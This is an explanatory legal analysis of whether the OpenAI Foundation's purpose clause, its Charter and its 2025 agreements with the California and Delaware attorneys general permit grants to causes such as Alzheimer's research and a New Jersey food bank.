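# Does OpenAI's charitable purpose limit the causes its foundation may fund?

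## What is being disputed?

The OpenAI Foundation, a Delaware charity founded in 2015, controls the company behind ChatGPT. Its stated purpose is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. OpenAI's Charter, a 2018 statement of principles, defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Since late 2025 the Foundation has had a great deal of money to give away. It funds work on the risks of AI, but also medical researchers and several hundred community groups across the United States. The dispute is over whether a charity whose purpose names AGI may fund causes such as Alzheimer's research or a food bank.

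Both examples are real. In *AI for Alzheimer's* (2026), Trefethen, who runs the Foundation's health grantmaking, announced that the Foundation was finalising more than $100 million in grants to six research institutions. Trefethen tied the grants to the AGI mission by arguing that Alzheimer's is a huge and worsening problem whose complexity makes it a good fit for AI. The food bank's connection to that mission is looser. Franklin Food Bank, in New Jersey, is on the list of 208 community groups that OpenAI published when the Foundation made its first round of community grants in December 2025. Those grants are unrestricted, so the food bank may spend its share on a new freezer. OpenAI acknowledged in its announcement that many of the groups had never worked with AI or had only begun to look into it.

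The dispute is over whether causes such as dementia research and feeding people fall within OpenAI's charitable purpose. Nobody seriously doubts that they are good causes or that the law counts them as charitable.

### How a research lab came to own a quarter of OpenAI

OpenAI began as a nonprofit research laboratory funded by donations, with Elon Musk among its early backers. In 2019 it set up a for-profit subsidiary to raise more money than donors would give. The nonprofit kept control. Investors could earn up to a fixed multiple of what they put in, and any profit beyond that would go to the nonprofit.

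Most of the work moved into the subsidiary, and the nonprofit shrank. Beaty (2026), in *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion*, used the nonprofit's public tax filings to show that its expenses fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019. In 2024 it received $4,433 in contributions and made $7.6 million in grants. Hardly anyone cared what it could properly fund, because it had so little to spend.

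By then OpenAI wanted to go further, and it proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. Kathy Jennings, the attorney general of Delaware, opened a review on 9 October 2024 and coordinated it with Rob Bonta, the attorney general of California. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the two officials pressed OpenAI to change course, and it then proposed to keep the nonprofit in charge. The revised deal closed on 28 October 2025, after both attorneys general had settled their conditions for allowing it.

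OpenAI calls the deal a recapitalization, meaning an exchange of one set of ownership claims for another. *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025), written by the chair of the board, gives OpenAI's account of it. The for-profit business became OpenAI Group PBC (the company). A public benefit corporation, or PBC, is a for-profit whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit alongside shareholders' interests. The nonprofit took the name OpenAI Foundation, but its purpose did not change. It kept the power to appoint and remove the company's directors, and it now holds shares in the company and a right to more if the company's value passes a certain milestone.

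The Foundation's stake came to about 26 percent, slightly less than the 27 percent that *OpenAI completes for-profit restructuring and grants Microsoft a 27% stake* (Nolan, 2025) reported for Microsoft. The Foundation controls the company because it alone picks the board, not because it can outvote the other shareholders. Its control is therefore separate from its wealth, and an argument about how it uses one does not necessarily apply to the other.

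Taylor put the foundation's stake at about $130 billion on the day of the deal. Two months later it stood at about $167 billion, including about $26.8 billion for the right to further shares, according to a tax filing that The New York Times obtained. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) excerpts the newspaper's report. The nonprofit had started 2025 with roughly $14 million. By estimated assets it is now the largest charity in the United States, ahead of Harvard University and the Gates Foundation. Its grants for 2025 came to about $41 million, or about 0.025 percent of what it owned at the end of the year.

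Nearly all of this wealth is in company shares that do not yet trade on a public market, though Inside Philanthropy (2026) reported that OpenAI filed confidentially in June 2026 to go public. A listing would make it easier for the Foundation to turn shares into grants. The founders wrote the Foundation's purpose for a small laboratory with a few donors, and the same purpose now governs the use of one of the world's biggest charitable fortunes.

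### What makes a charity's purpose binding

An ordinary company belongs to its shareholders. They elect the directors and share in the profits, and if they decide to switch from making cars to making soap, outsiders can rarely object. A charity has no owners. It may make a profit of any size, but it must use that profit for its charitable purpose and may not pay it out to the people who founded it, fund it or run it. The Foundation has no shareholders, even though it is itself a shareholder in OpenAI's for-profit company.

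OpenAI's charitable purpose comes from the purpose clause of its certificate of incorporation, the document that founders file with a state to create a corporation. A mission statement on a website or a letter from the chair may help explain the clause but cannot replace it. This matters because OpenAI has described its mission in many places over the years, not always in the same words.

Directors owe duties to the corporation. They must inform themselves and decide with reasonable care, and they must be loyal, acting for the corporation's good and not their own. In a business, loyalty ultimately means serving the shareholders. A charity has no shareholders, so its directors owe their loyalty to its purpose. Some scholars describe a separate duty of obedience, which requires directors to keep a charity to its stated purpose, while others think the duty of loyalty already requires this. On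 either view, a director who knowingly spends the charity's money outside its purpose risks breaching a duty.

The people a charity serves are usually too many, too scattered or too poor to hold its directors to their obligations, and most have no right to sue. State law therefore gives the job to the attorney general, who acts for the public. The Delaware Department of Justice says that its attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, and that OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity". California's attorney general also has a say, because OpenAI has its headquarters there and California law protects charitable assets in the state.

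Aprill's *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?* explains why the OpenAI Foundation, despite its name, still qualifies as a public charity rather than a private foundation under federal tax law. A private foundation is typically a charity funded by one family or company, such as the Gates Foundation, and it faces stricter rules than other charities about how much it must pay out and how it may deal with insiders. The classification makes little difference to whether the OpenAI Foundation may fund Alzheimer's work and food banks. Federal law requires both kinds of charity to spend their money on charitable purposes, and these grants easily qualify. Any tighter limit would come from the Foundation's own purpose and the state law that makes that purpose binding.

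How much a charity's purpose limits its spending depends on how the founders wrote it. A general charitable purpose covers any public good. The Rockefeller Foundation, for example, describes itself as promoting "the well-being of humanity", and a board with a mandate like that can pay for vaccines one year and school buildings the next. A specific purpose names a cause. Lever for Change's *Franklin Food Bank* records the mission of that food bank, one of the disputed grantees, as meeting local people's need for food and treating them with dignity while doing so. Its directors could buy a delivery van, since a van moves food, and could probably fund a cooking class. Rescuing the town's youth orchestra would fall outside the food bank's purpose, even if the orchestra were an excellent cause and the food bank had cash to spare. Reasonable people will disagree about how weak the connection to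 food can be before spending falls outside that purpose.

OpenAI's purpose has features of both categories. It names a particular technology, as a specific purpose would, but its goal of benefiting all of humanity is as broad as anything in the Rockefeller Foundation's description. Much of the disagreement about the OpenAI Foundation's grants arises because some readers give more weight to the technology and others to the goal.

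### What may it fund, what comes first, and who can enforce it?

Arguments about the Foundation tend to run three matters together, and people who seem to disagree are sometimes talking about different ones.

One dispute is about permission, meaning which causes the Foundation may fund at all. This is the plainest form of the question about Alzheimer's and the food bank, and the answer for any particular grant is yes or no. The Foundation evidently thinks it has wide latitude. Taylor (2026), in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, called the mission "a multi-faceted endeavor". Makanju, in *AI for Civil Society and Philanthropy*, asked how to ensure that AGI benefits everyone, and then how AI can help communities with their current problems. The Foundation uses this latitude most in its community grants. When it chose a second group of recipients in October 2026, including arts organizations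 and local newsrooms, it let them use any AI tool they liked or none (OpenAI Foundation, *Supporting Communities*, 2026).

Even if every grant fell within the charity's purpose, a critic could still object to the board's priorities. If the board spent 90% of its grant money on medicine and 10% on the dangers of AI, for example, the critic could say that it had neglected the charity's main purpose. It is not obvious whether the law recognises that complaint. The Delaware Department of Justice wrote of the "ongoing primacy of the nonprofit’s public safety mission", which sounds like a ranking, but it might apply only to how the company builds and releases its models, and not to how the foundation divides its grants.

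Enforcement is also limited, because the law lets very few people challenge a grant in court for falling outside the purpose. If none of them does, even an improper grant stands. The absence of a lawsuit is therefore weak evidence that the Foundation's giving is lawful, and a convincing argument that a grant is unlawful would not by itself stop the money. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026) reports concern among nonprofits and foundations about how independent the Foundation is from the company and to whom it answers.

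Much of the public dispute over OpenAI's mission is about its business rather than its grants. Musk's lawsuit, for example, claimed that OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and others had betrayed the nonprofit's mission in pursuit of profit. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University who specializes in nonprofits, told Beaty that people look mostly at whether the new wealth serves a charitable end, but that it is just as important to ask whether the product itself serves humanity as the founders envisioned. Someone could think OpenAI went badly wrong in 2019 but have no objection to a grant for Alzheimer's research, or the other way around.

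There are roughly three readings of what OpenAI's charitable purpose allows its foundation to fund. On the safety-only reading, the purpose covers only work to make AGI safe and well governed. On the AGI-linked reading, it also covers any charitable work with a real connection to AI's development, effects or benefits. On the general-benefit reading, spending wealth earned from AI on any public good fulfils the purpose.

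The safety-only reading rules out both of the grants in the opening question. The general-benefit reading allows both, and would allow the food bank's grant even if nobody there used a computer. Under the AGI-linked reading, the answer depends on the details of each grant. The Alzheimer's grant is clearly connected to AI because it pays for drugs that scientists design with AI and for data to train new models. The food bank's case depends largely on whether an invitation to explore AI, which the recipient is free to decline, counts as a real connection.

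None of these readings determines which causes the Foundation should fund first. Someone who accepts the general-benefit reading, and so would let the Foundation fund almost anything, can still hold that AI safety should take priority.

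## What do OpenAI's founding documents say its purpose is?

OpenAI has filed two purpose clauses with the state of Delaware. The first, from December 2015, committed the nonprofit to funding AI technology and did not mention AGI. The second, from April 2020, commits it to ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. It also lists kinds of work the nonprofit may support, several of which go beyond safety. The 2020 clause appears to still be in force, so the three readings have to fit it.

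Critics and OpenAI's lawyers have quoted other texts, such as the Charter and official forms, as if they stated the legal purpose. These texts differ in wording, sometimes in ways that would change what the Foundation could fund.

### The 2015 certificate

OpenAI filed its certificate of incorporation on 8 December 2015. A copy is included in its *Initial Registration Form* (2017), which it filed to register as a charity in California. Article Third limits the nonprofit to charitable and educational purposes as federal tax law defines them, which is standard language for an American charity. Its "specific purpose" is "to provide funding for research, development and distribution of technology related to" AI. The resulting technology is to benefit the public, and the nonprofit will try to make it open source, meaning free for anyone to use and modify, "when applicable". The article also rules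 out private gain.

This clause does not mention AGI, humanity or safety. It was wider than the present one because it covered any technology related to AI, however modest, but much narrower because everything in it concerns technology. A grant to help biologists build an AI model of dementia would have fitted it fairly well, while a grant to a food bank for a new freezer would have been very hard to defend.

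The clause also describes OpenAI as a funder of research, although OpenAI planned from the start to do research itself. The difference probably never mattered, because paying its own researchers is one way of funding research.

Article Third ends by stating that, "In furtherance of its purposes", the nonprofit is to engage in any lawful activity open to Delaware nonprofits. This gives OpenAI the ordinary powers of a corporation, such as renting offices and signing contracts, to pursue the purposes already stated. It doesn't add to those purposes, and Article Fourth confines the nonprofit's operations to them.

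Article Fifth applies the limit to the nonprofit's property as well as its activities. The property is "irrevocably dedicated to the purposes in Article THREE", and none of the nonprofit's income or assets may ever benefit a director, an officer or any other private person. Article Third opens with charitable purposes in general, so a defender of broad grantmaking could argue that any charitable use would honour the dedication. But the article's sentence about a specific purpose would then have no effect.

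The rule for winding up the nonprofit is looser. After paying its debts, OpenAI could give what was left to any tax-exempt organisation with charitable, educational or religious purposes, or to federal, state or local government for a public purpose. The recipient did not need any connection with AI, so the money could have gone to a food bank, which OpenAI would have struggled to fund while it was operating.

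The dissolution clause is weak evidence for the general-benefit reading. It might suggest that the founders were content for the money to go to any good cause, but federal tax law requires a charity's assets to stay in charitable use when it closes, so they needed a clause of this kind whatever they wanted. The contrast with the purpose clause may even count against broad grantmaking, because it shows that the drafters could write "any charity" when they meant it. The 2020 certificate presumably kept some version of the dedication and dissolution clauses for the same tax reasons, though it could have narrowed the list of recipients.

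OpenAI adopted its first bylaws, the corporation's internal rules, in January 2016. They include an article on grants, so the founders expected OpenAI to give money away as well as spend it. The article lets the nonprofit make grants "for the purposes expressed in this corporation's Certificate". The board can choose the recipients, but every grant must serve those purposes. It has "absolute discretion" to refuse a grant, and it may also withdraw its approval and use the money elsewhere within the same purposes.

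OpenAI must have changed these bylaws since, because they cap the board at seven directors and OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter from its lawyers to Rob Bonta, lists eight independent directors. Even if the grants article has been removed, the limit still applies, because a Delaware corporation's bylaws cannot override its certificate.

### How AGI entered the certificate

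The AGI wording appeared in OpenAI's Charter in 2018, two years before it entered the certificate. OpenAI described the Charter as "the principles we use to execute on OpenAI's mission", and stated that mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. OpenAI would try to build safe and beneficial AGI itself, but would also consider the mission fulfilled if its work helped others to do so. Building AGI was therefore a means to the mission that OpenAI could in principle leave to others.

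The Charter also contains promises. The best known is that if a safety-conscious project that shared OpenAI's values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping it.

*Not for Private Gain* (2025), an open letter from former OpenAI employees, legal scholars and others opposing the original restructuring plan, dates the amended certificate to 23 April 2020. The *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), in which a coalition of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations asked Bonta to intervene, quotes more of the certificate's purpose clause. The coalition took the text from a brief that Delaware's attorney general filed in Musk's lawsuit in December 2024. The two purpose clauses compare as follows.

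| | December 2015 | April 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Specific purpose | Fund the research, development and distribution of AI-related technology | Ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity |
| AI research | Fund it | Conduct it, fund it or both, as part of the specific purpose |
| Safety | Not mentioned | Support safe development and distribution; support work on safety policy |
| Wider effects of AI | Not mentioned | Distribute the technology's "associated benefits"; analyse its impact on society; support related educational and economic work |
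| Sharing the technology | Seek to make it open source "when applicable" | Seek to distribute it for the public benefit "when applicable" |

The 2020 clause states the nonprofit's specific purpose as "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity", and expressly includes conducting or funding AI research. A second sentence also allows the nonprofit to research or otherwise support efforts to "safely develop and distribute" the technology and its "associated benefits". It gives examples of this work, including analysing how the technology affects society and supporting "related educational, economic, and safety policy research and initiatives".

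These additions matter more to the grants than the opening phrase does. They make it clear that the nonprofit may support other people's work, and that the work need not be technical, since "initiatives" covers more than research papers. The text refers to safety twice, in the word "safely" and as a field of policy, but it also lists education and economics. Anyone who holds the safety-only reading has to explain why those two are included. The general-benefit reading has a different difficulty, because "associated" and "related" both tie the permitted work to the technology, though how much those words exclude is open to argument.

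The 2020 amendment also removed a commitment to release technology openly. The *Petition for Attorney General Action* called this an illegal diversion of charitable assets. It accepted that there are reasons to worry about open-source AI, but argued that OpenAI made the change to maximise profits. OpenAI's lawyers replied that the nonprofit's charitable assets "have always been dedicated to charitable purposes". This does not fully answer the complaint, which was about one particular purpose rather than charity in general. However, the original commitment was weak, because OpenAI had undertaken only to "seek to" release technology openly when applicable. Whether assets acquired before 2020 are still bound by the old clause is a separate legal question.

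OpenAI has probably amended the certificate again since then, at least to change its name. Aprill notes a 2025 name change, which would have required an amendment if it changed the legal name, because a Delaware corporation's certificate includes its name.

OpenAI and the attorneys general announced nothing to suggest that the purpose clause also changed. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), signed the day before the deal closed, provides that the nonprofit's mission "as currently codified in its Certificate of Incorporation" would remain its mission. The Delaware Department of Justice also announced that the current mission would stay in place after the deal.

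### What OpenAI has told the tax authorities

Most American charities file an annual return, Form 990, with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency. In answer to the first question, they briefly describe the organisation's "mission or most significant activities". The IRS makes the returns public, and OpenAI's answers have attracted more attention than its certificate has.

Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, compared the answers year by year. In 2018 OpenAI dropped a passage about building AI as part of a larger community and openly sharing its plans. In 2020 it changed "humanity as a whole" to "humanity". The 2021 answer was the first to mention general-purpose AI, and the marked-up text in Fortune (2026) shows that OpenAI also replaced "goal" with "mission" that year. By the 2022 return, the mission was to build general-purpose AI that "safely benefits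 humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The 2023 return kept that wording. In the 2024 return, OpenAI shortened the answer to ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, removing "safely" and the words about financial return.

In early 2026, the management scholar Alnoor Ebrahim pointed out the missing word in *Does AI Serve Society or Shareholders*. He noted that the edit came as OpenAI was becoming a business increasingly focused on profits. He thought it newsworthy because OpenAI was facing product safety lawsuits that alleged harms including psychological manipulation and wrongful death.

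OpenAI chose to add "safely" to its public mission and chose to remove it two years later, so the deletion is reasonable evidence of what it wanted to emphasise. It is very weak evidence about the legal purpose, because the new answer repeats the opening phrase of the 2020 purpose clause almost word for word, while the older answers departed from the certificate. OpenAI's *Form 990* (2020), which covers the year of the amendment, still gave the goal as advancing "digital intelligence", a term that appears in neither purpose clause.

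The second sentence of OpenAI's purpose clause refers to safe development. OpenAI's tax return now reproduces only the first part of the clause, but shortening the return did not remove safety from OpenAI's legal purpose.

The mission stated in the 2022 and 2023 returns was to *build* general-purpose AI. If these older returns defined the nonprofit's legal purpose, almost its whole grant programme would be in doubt, including much of its funding for safety research elsewhere.

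### Why the certificate outranks the rest

A corporation's certificate states the purposes for which the state allows it to exist, and changing them takes a formal decision and a new filing. Rose Chan Loui, a specialist in nonprofit law at UCLA, uses the certificate to identify OpenAI's legal purpose. The 2025 agreement with California also relies on the certificate. It requires the board to carry out the charitable purpose in accordance with the certificate, and treats the Charter as principles for executing the mission.

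The Foundation's grants fall under the Foundation's certificate, not its tax returns or web pages. A tax return describes the charity for one year, staff can reword that description in the next year's return, and a web page can change at any time. The company has a separate certificate, which adopts the charitable mission as the company's public benefit, according to Not for Private Gain's *November update*. That certificate governs the company, not the Foundation's grants.

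Some of the confusion comes from the word "charter", which corporate lawyers often use to mean a certificate of incorporation. OpenAI's Charter is the statement of principles on its website. In their letter to Bonta, OpenAI's lawyers gave the mission "as stated in the Nonprofit's Charter" and cited the web page.

The slip is harmless for the opening phrase, on which the two texts agree. But the certificate's sentence about associated benefits and policy work is not in the Charter's mission statement, and the Charter's promise to help a rival that is close to AGI is not in the quoted purpose clause. A critic who wants to hold the Foundation to the Charter's promises would need another legal basis for them.

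Elsewhere in the same letter, the lawyers gave the mission as "to develop AGI that benefits all of humanity", which is a different purpose from ensuring that AGI benefits humanity. An organisation that exists to develop AGI has little reason to fund food or medicine, while one that exists to ensure that AGI turns out well might have some. Not for Private Gain stresses this distinction and quotes Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, who said in 2019 that the true mission was for AGI to go well for humanity, whoever built it. The certificate supports Brockman's version.

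OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), a contract with investors, gives another version of the mission, which is to ensure that *safe* AGI is developed and benefits everyone. Under the agreement, this mission takes precedence over any obligation to make a profit. The agreement is good evidence of what OpenAI told its investors, but a contract with investors in one affiliate cannot change the purpose of the parent charity.

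Critics have made the same kind of mistake. Public Citizen (2024), a consumer advocacy group, urged Bonta to investigate whether to seek OpenAI's dissolution. It quoted a line from the 2017 California registration, about research to advance digital intelligence for humanity's benefit, as the nonprofit's "express purpose". But that line was OpenAI's answer to a request to describe its "primary activity". The purpose clause was in the certificate attached to the same form and was worded quite differently. OpenAI had replaced that clause nearly four years before Public Citizen wrote.

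OpenAI and its regulators have also described its current purpose as its original one. In its counterclaims against Musk, OpenAI (2025) told a federal court that its "one mission" since December 2015 had been to ensure that AGI benefits all humanity. The Delaware Department of Justice stated in an October 2025 press release that OpenAI was incorporated in 2015 with that mission, "including through the safe development and distribution of such technology". The 2015 certificate contains no such mission. The press release fairly summarizes the 2020 clause but gives it the wrong date. The error is odd because the same office had quoted the 2020 clause in court ten months earlier.

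The claim of a single mission is reasonable as a description of what the founders hoped for. Their public announcement in December 2015 set the goal of advancing digital intelligence for the benefit of humanity as a whole, but they did not put that goal in the legally binding document. The misdating hardly matters for a grant that the Foundation makes today from its current wealth. It matters more for early donations. Not for Private Gain puts the total that OpenAI raised from donors at $130.5 million, and at least some of that arrived while the 2015 clause was in force.

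The lesser documents could still affect the outcome of a court case. As Not for Private Gain explains, courts in Delaware and California interpret a certificate much as they interpret a contract. A Delaware judge applies the plain meaning of the words and looks at outside evidence only if they are ambiguous. A California judge considers outside evidence more readily, as long as it supports a meaning the words could reasonably have. "Benefits all of humanity" may well be ambiguous enough for judges in either state to consider such evidence.

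The 2018 Charter would probably be the most useful of these texts for interpreting the quoted purpose clause. OpenAI wrote it two years before the amendment, in nearly the same words, and it defines AGI, which the clause does not. Documents from after 2020 would be weaker guides to what the clause meant when OpenAI adopted it, especially those OpenAI wrote after the dispute began, such as the 2024 tax return and the principles it published in 2026. According to Index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version*, the 2026 principles replaced many of the Charter's commitments with suggestions for governments and the rest of the industry.

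## What did the 2025 agreements with the attorneys general settle?

The 2025 agreements settled who would control OpenAI's business. They did not change the Foundation's purpose or decide which grants fit it. The California agreement does not list causes to fund, set the share of funding each should get, or reserve money for AI safety, and the Delaware agreement follows it almost paragraph for paragraph. Both require the Foundation's directors to serve its mission, but the certificate of incorporation still determines whether that mission covers Alzheimer's research or a food bank.

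OpenAI and the California Attorney General signed a memorandum of understanding dated 27 October 2025. Delaware's Attorney General, Kathy Jennings, announced a Statement of No Objection the next day. Both documents respond to OpenAI's recapitalization, and most of their terms concern the company, including who appoints its board and who can stop it from releasing a model.

### What California requires of the Foundation's spending

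Paragraph 3 of the memorandum provides that the nonprofit's mission, as its certificate then stated it, "will remain its mission as of the Recapitalization". This commits OpenAI to keeping the purpose clause unchanged through the date of the deal, but nothing in the paragraph stops the board from amending it later. The paragraph also defines the mission only by reference to the certificate, without quoting or explaining the clause, so the deal did not resolve any uncertainty about what "benefits all of humanity" means.

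Under paragraph 5 of the memorandum, directors owe their duties to the nonprofit, its mission and its public beneficiaries. They must "act in support and furtherance of the Mission", and with the loyalty and care that Delaware law demands. Because the memorandum lists the first duty separately from loyalty and care, it looks much like the duty of obedience that some scholars recognise. These duties have no exception for grants, so a director who votes for one should be able to explain how it serves the mission.

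Paragraph 6 of the memorandum comes closest to a rule about spending. It requires the board to have the nonprofit "carry out its charitable purpose in accordance with its Certificate of Incorporation". The nonprofit already had this duty. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who paraphrased the memorandum in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, also described it as "already presumably required".

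The promise still has some value to the state. Before the memorandum, a California attorney general who sued over a grant might have had to argue about how far the state can supervise a Delaware charity. The memorandum's opening recitals describe the office's authority over out-of-state nonprofits that do business or hold assets in California, "such as the NFP", and in paragraph 24 OpenAI accepts the jurisdiction of a San Francisco court. If the attorney general sued there, claiming that the grant to Franklin Food Bank broke paragraph 6, the dispute over authority would be much shorter. But the state would still have to show that the certificate excludes the grant, and the judge would have to choose between the same three readings as before.

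Paragraph 6 also states that the nonprofit's assets in California "benefit the People of California", and in one recital OpenAI looks forward to bringing "meaningful benefits to the state" through a very large nonprofit. These lines are weak evidence that the state expected the nonprofit to fund general good works, because they describe the nonprofit and do not add to its purposes. They also would not support a grant to Franklin Food Bank, which is in New Jersey.

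Paragraph 13 requires the company to give the Foundation, free of charge, the services it reasonably needs for its mission, including access to advanced research, AI models and the company's employees. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. The arrangement cannot end without the Foundation's written consent. The Foundation could get computing help for a dementia laboratory, for example, or engineers to advise a group studying AI risks. In each case the help must support the mission, but the paragraph does not specify which causes do. The details are in a separate contract between the Foundation and the company, which OpenAI had not published when the campaign Not For Private Gain (2026) reviewed its compliance with the agreements.

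None of these paragraphs specifies how the Foundation must divide its money. The memorandum sets no targets that the Foundation would miss by spending everything on medicine for five years, and it sets no minimum for annual giving.

When the deal closed, OpenAI pledged $25 billion to health and curing diseases and to technical solutions for "AI resilience", meaning society's ability to cope with AI's risks, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025). The pledge is not a term of the California memorandum, which does not mention the $25 billion and, under paragraph 25, contains "all the terms and conditions agreed upon by the Parties". California therefore can't enforce the pledge under the memorandum, and the Foundation can't cite the memorandum as approval of it. Paragraph 25 also rules out any unwritten side agreement that part of the money would go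 to safety.

The terms on control make spending easier in one respect. Under paragraph 2, the Foundation's power to appoint the company's directors comes from a special class of shares, Class N, rather than from its 26 percent stake. The Foundation could therefore sell that whole stake and still control the board, as Fortune (2026) pointed out.

### Why the safety rule does not apply to grants

Paragraph 8 contains the memorandum's strongest language about safety, but it applies to decisions by the company's directors, not to the Foundation's budget. It requires the company's certificate to say that directors must consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, on "safety and security issues related to the OpenAI enterprise".

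Directors of a public benefit corporation could ordinarily consider the financial loss when deciding whether to delay a new model that seemed dangerous. Paragraph 8 prohibits the company's directors from doing so, even if the delay would cost the company a billion dollars.

The Foundation's directors, by contrast, have no shareholder returns to weigh when they award grants. If they are dividing $100 million between Alzheimer's research and AI safety research, an instruction to consider only the mission does not determine which they should prefer. They must first decide what the mission includes, which is the point in dispute.

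Paragraph 8 covers decisions by members of the Safety and Security Committee, a committee of the Foundation's board that oversees the company's safety practices and can halt the release of a model. It does not cover their votes on the Foundation's grants, because it applies to members only "in their capacities as such", and paragraph 9 describes their work as overseeing safety practices in "model development and deployment". When they vote on a grant to a university, they are acting as ordinary directors of a charity.

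Some grants, such as money for outsiders to look for dangers in OpenAI's models, might still count as safety issues related to the company. Not For Private Gain raised the concern that OpenAI might be biased against funding such work because the findings could be expensive for it. If paragraph 8 did apply, it would forbid the directors from rejecting such a grant for that reason, but it would not make them move money from medicine to safety.

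Not For Private Gain, whose lawyers had strong reasons to read the rule broadly, regretted that it does not expressly cover other company decisions in which profit and mission might conflict, such as lobbying. If the rule does not clearly cover the company's own lobbying on AI policy, it is very hard to argue that it covers a charity's grant for dementia research.

### Notice, meetings and reports

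Paragraph 19 requires the Foundation to give California at least 21 days' written notice before consenting to a change of control of the company, a change to the company's mission, a reduction in the rights of the Class N shares, or a move of either headquarters out of the state. Paragraph 20 allows the attorney general to hire experts to review OpenAI's proposal and charge the reasonable cost to the Foundation. A document that leaves out material facts does not count as notice.

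This list includes moving the Foundation's office to another state, such as Nevada, but it does not include grants. Even a billion-dollar grant to a hospital would not require the Foundation to notify the state in advance.

The list also omits changes to the Foundation's own purpose clause. This is odd, because the list does cover changes to the company's mission, which is copied from that clause. The drafters may have thought paragraph 3 was enough, since it provides that the company's mission "will be identical to that of the NFP". If the Foundation changed only its own purpose, the two would no longer match. If it also changed the company's mission, that change would require 21 days' notice. A cautious board would probably give notice either way, but a less cautious one could argue that paragraph 3 required the two missions to match only when the deal closed.

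Two other rules would reveal such a change, but neither would give an attorney general three weeks to object. An amendment to the certificate takes effect only after the corporation files it with Delaware, and that filing would make the change public at about the same time. Charities must also report significant changes to their governing documents on their federal tax return, which could follow many months later. If California charity law separately requires advance notice of such a change, the memorandum does not remove that duty, because the attorney general "reserves all rights and waives none".

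California's attorney general's office is more likely to learn about grants through meetings. Paragraph 18 requires members of the Foundation's Mission and Strategy Committee to be available to the office twice a year, and senior people from the company every quarter. OpenAI must also supply timely information about its operations and its "progress towards its mission". An official could ask at a meeting, for example, why the Foundation had funded a food bank. The paragraph does not require the Foundation to change its plans if the official objects to the answer.

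The public gets less information. Paragraph 17 requires the company to publish a report on its progress towards its mission at least once a year, but no paragraph requires the Foundation to publish or explain its grants. Not For Private Gain expected the first report to feature the Foundation's giving prominently anyway, because OpenAI likes to talk about it. It asked OpenAI to explain in the report how the spending furthers the mission. The company had not published a report by September 2026, when the first was nearly due.

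### How Delaware's statement compares

Not For Private Gain matched the paragraphs of the two agreements. The table shows the pairs that matter most for spending.

| Subject | California | Delaware | Effect on the Foundation's grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission unchanged by the deal | ¶3 | ¶2 | Keeps the existing purpose clause |
| The Charter | ¶4 | ¶3 | Guides how the company carries out the mission |
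| Directors' duties | ¶5 | ¶4 | Grants must serve the mission |
| Purpose carried out under the certificate | ¶6 | None | Gives California a claim under the agreement if a grant is outside the purpose |
| Only the mission counts on safety | ¶8 | ¶6 | None in practice |
| Free use of the company's resources | ¶13 | ¶11 | Adds staff and technology to cash |
| Annual public report | ¶17 | ¶15 | Required of the company |
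| Meetings with officials | ¶18 | ¶16 | A chance to ask about grants |
| Advance notice | ¶19 | ¶17 | Does not cover grants |

Delaware's paragraph 6, on safety and security, is worded almost identically to California's paragraph 8. The remaining differences mostly reflect California's interest in keeping OpenAI in the state.

Delaware has no counterpart to California's paragraph 6, a separate promise to carry out the charitable purpose. This matters less because the Foundation is a Delaware corporation, and Delaware law already binds it to its certificate. Delaware's statement also covers the directors' duties to the mission. A Delaware official could rely on the certificate and those duties to challenge a grant.

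Not For Private Gain describes Delaware's notice requirement as covering a change of control, a change to the company's mission and a reduction in the Class N rights. As in California, a change to the Foundation's purpose is not on the list. The Delaware Department of Justice's press release, which summarises some of the conditions loosely, says the attorney general would get advance notice of "significant changes in corporate governance", a phrase that would surely cover a new purpose for the Foundation.

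### What a non-objection is worth

Under paragraph 22 of the memorandum, California's attorney general "shall not object to the Recapitalization". This was a promise not to use the power to challenge the transaction, and it was all OpenAI needed from the state. It did not cover the Foundation's future grants, so the attorney general did not approve them by letting the recapitalization proceed.

Even the promise about the recapitalization has conditions. California relied on OpenAI's statements, including that the deal was financially fair or reasonable to the nonprofit. The promise held only if OpenAI had left out no material facts, no material change had made its information out of date, and the nonprofit's board gave its approval.

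The memorandum is nonetheless written as a binding agreement. The signatories confirmed that they had authority to bind their sides, neither side can end the agreement without the other's written consent, and disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. Delaware's document is instead a statement by the attorney general, who obtained OpenAI's commitments as a condition of issuing it. Jennings's review of the deal ended without a lawsuit, although the Delaware Office of the Governor's *Governor Meyer Issues Statement on Delaware Department of Justice Settlement with OpenAI* (2025) used the word "settlement" in its headline.

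The journalist Garrison Lovely reported in the newsletter Obsolete that neither attorney general would object as long as OpenAI met the conditions, and that both had reserved the right to go to court in a dispute. Jennings told the Financial Times that her office was "not shy to go into the courtroom". A Delaware case would most likely go to the Court of Chancery, which hears disputes about how the state's corporations are run.

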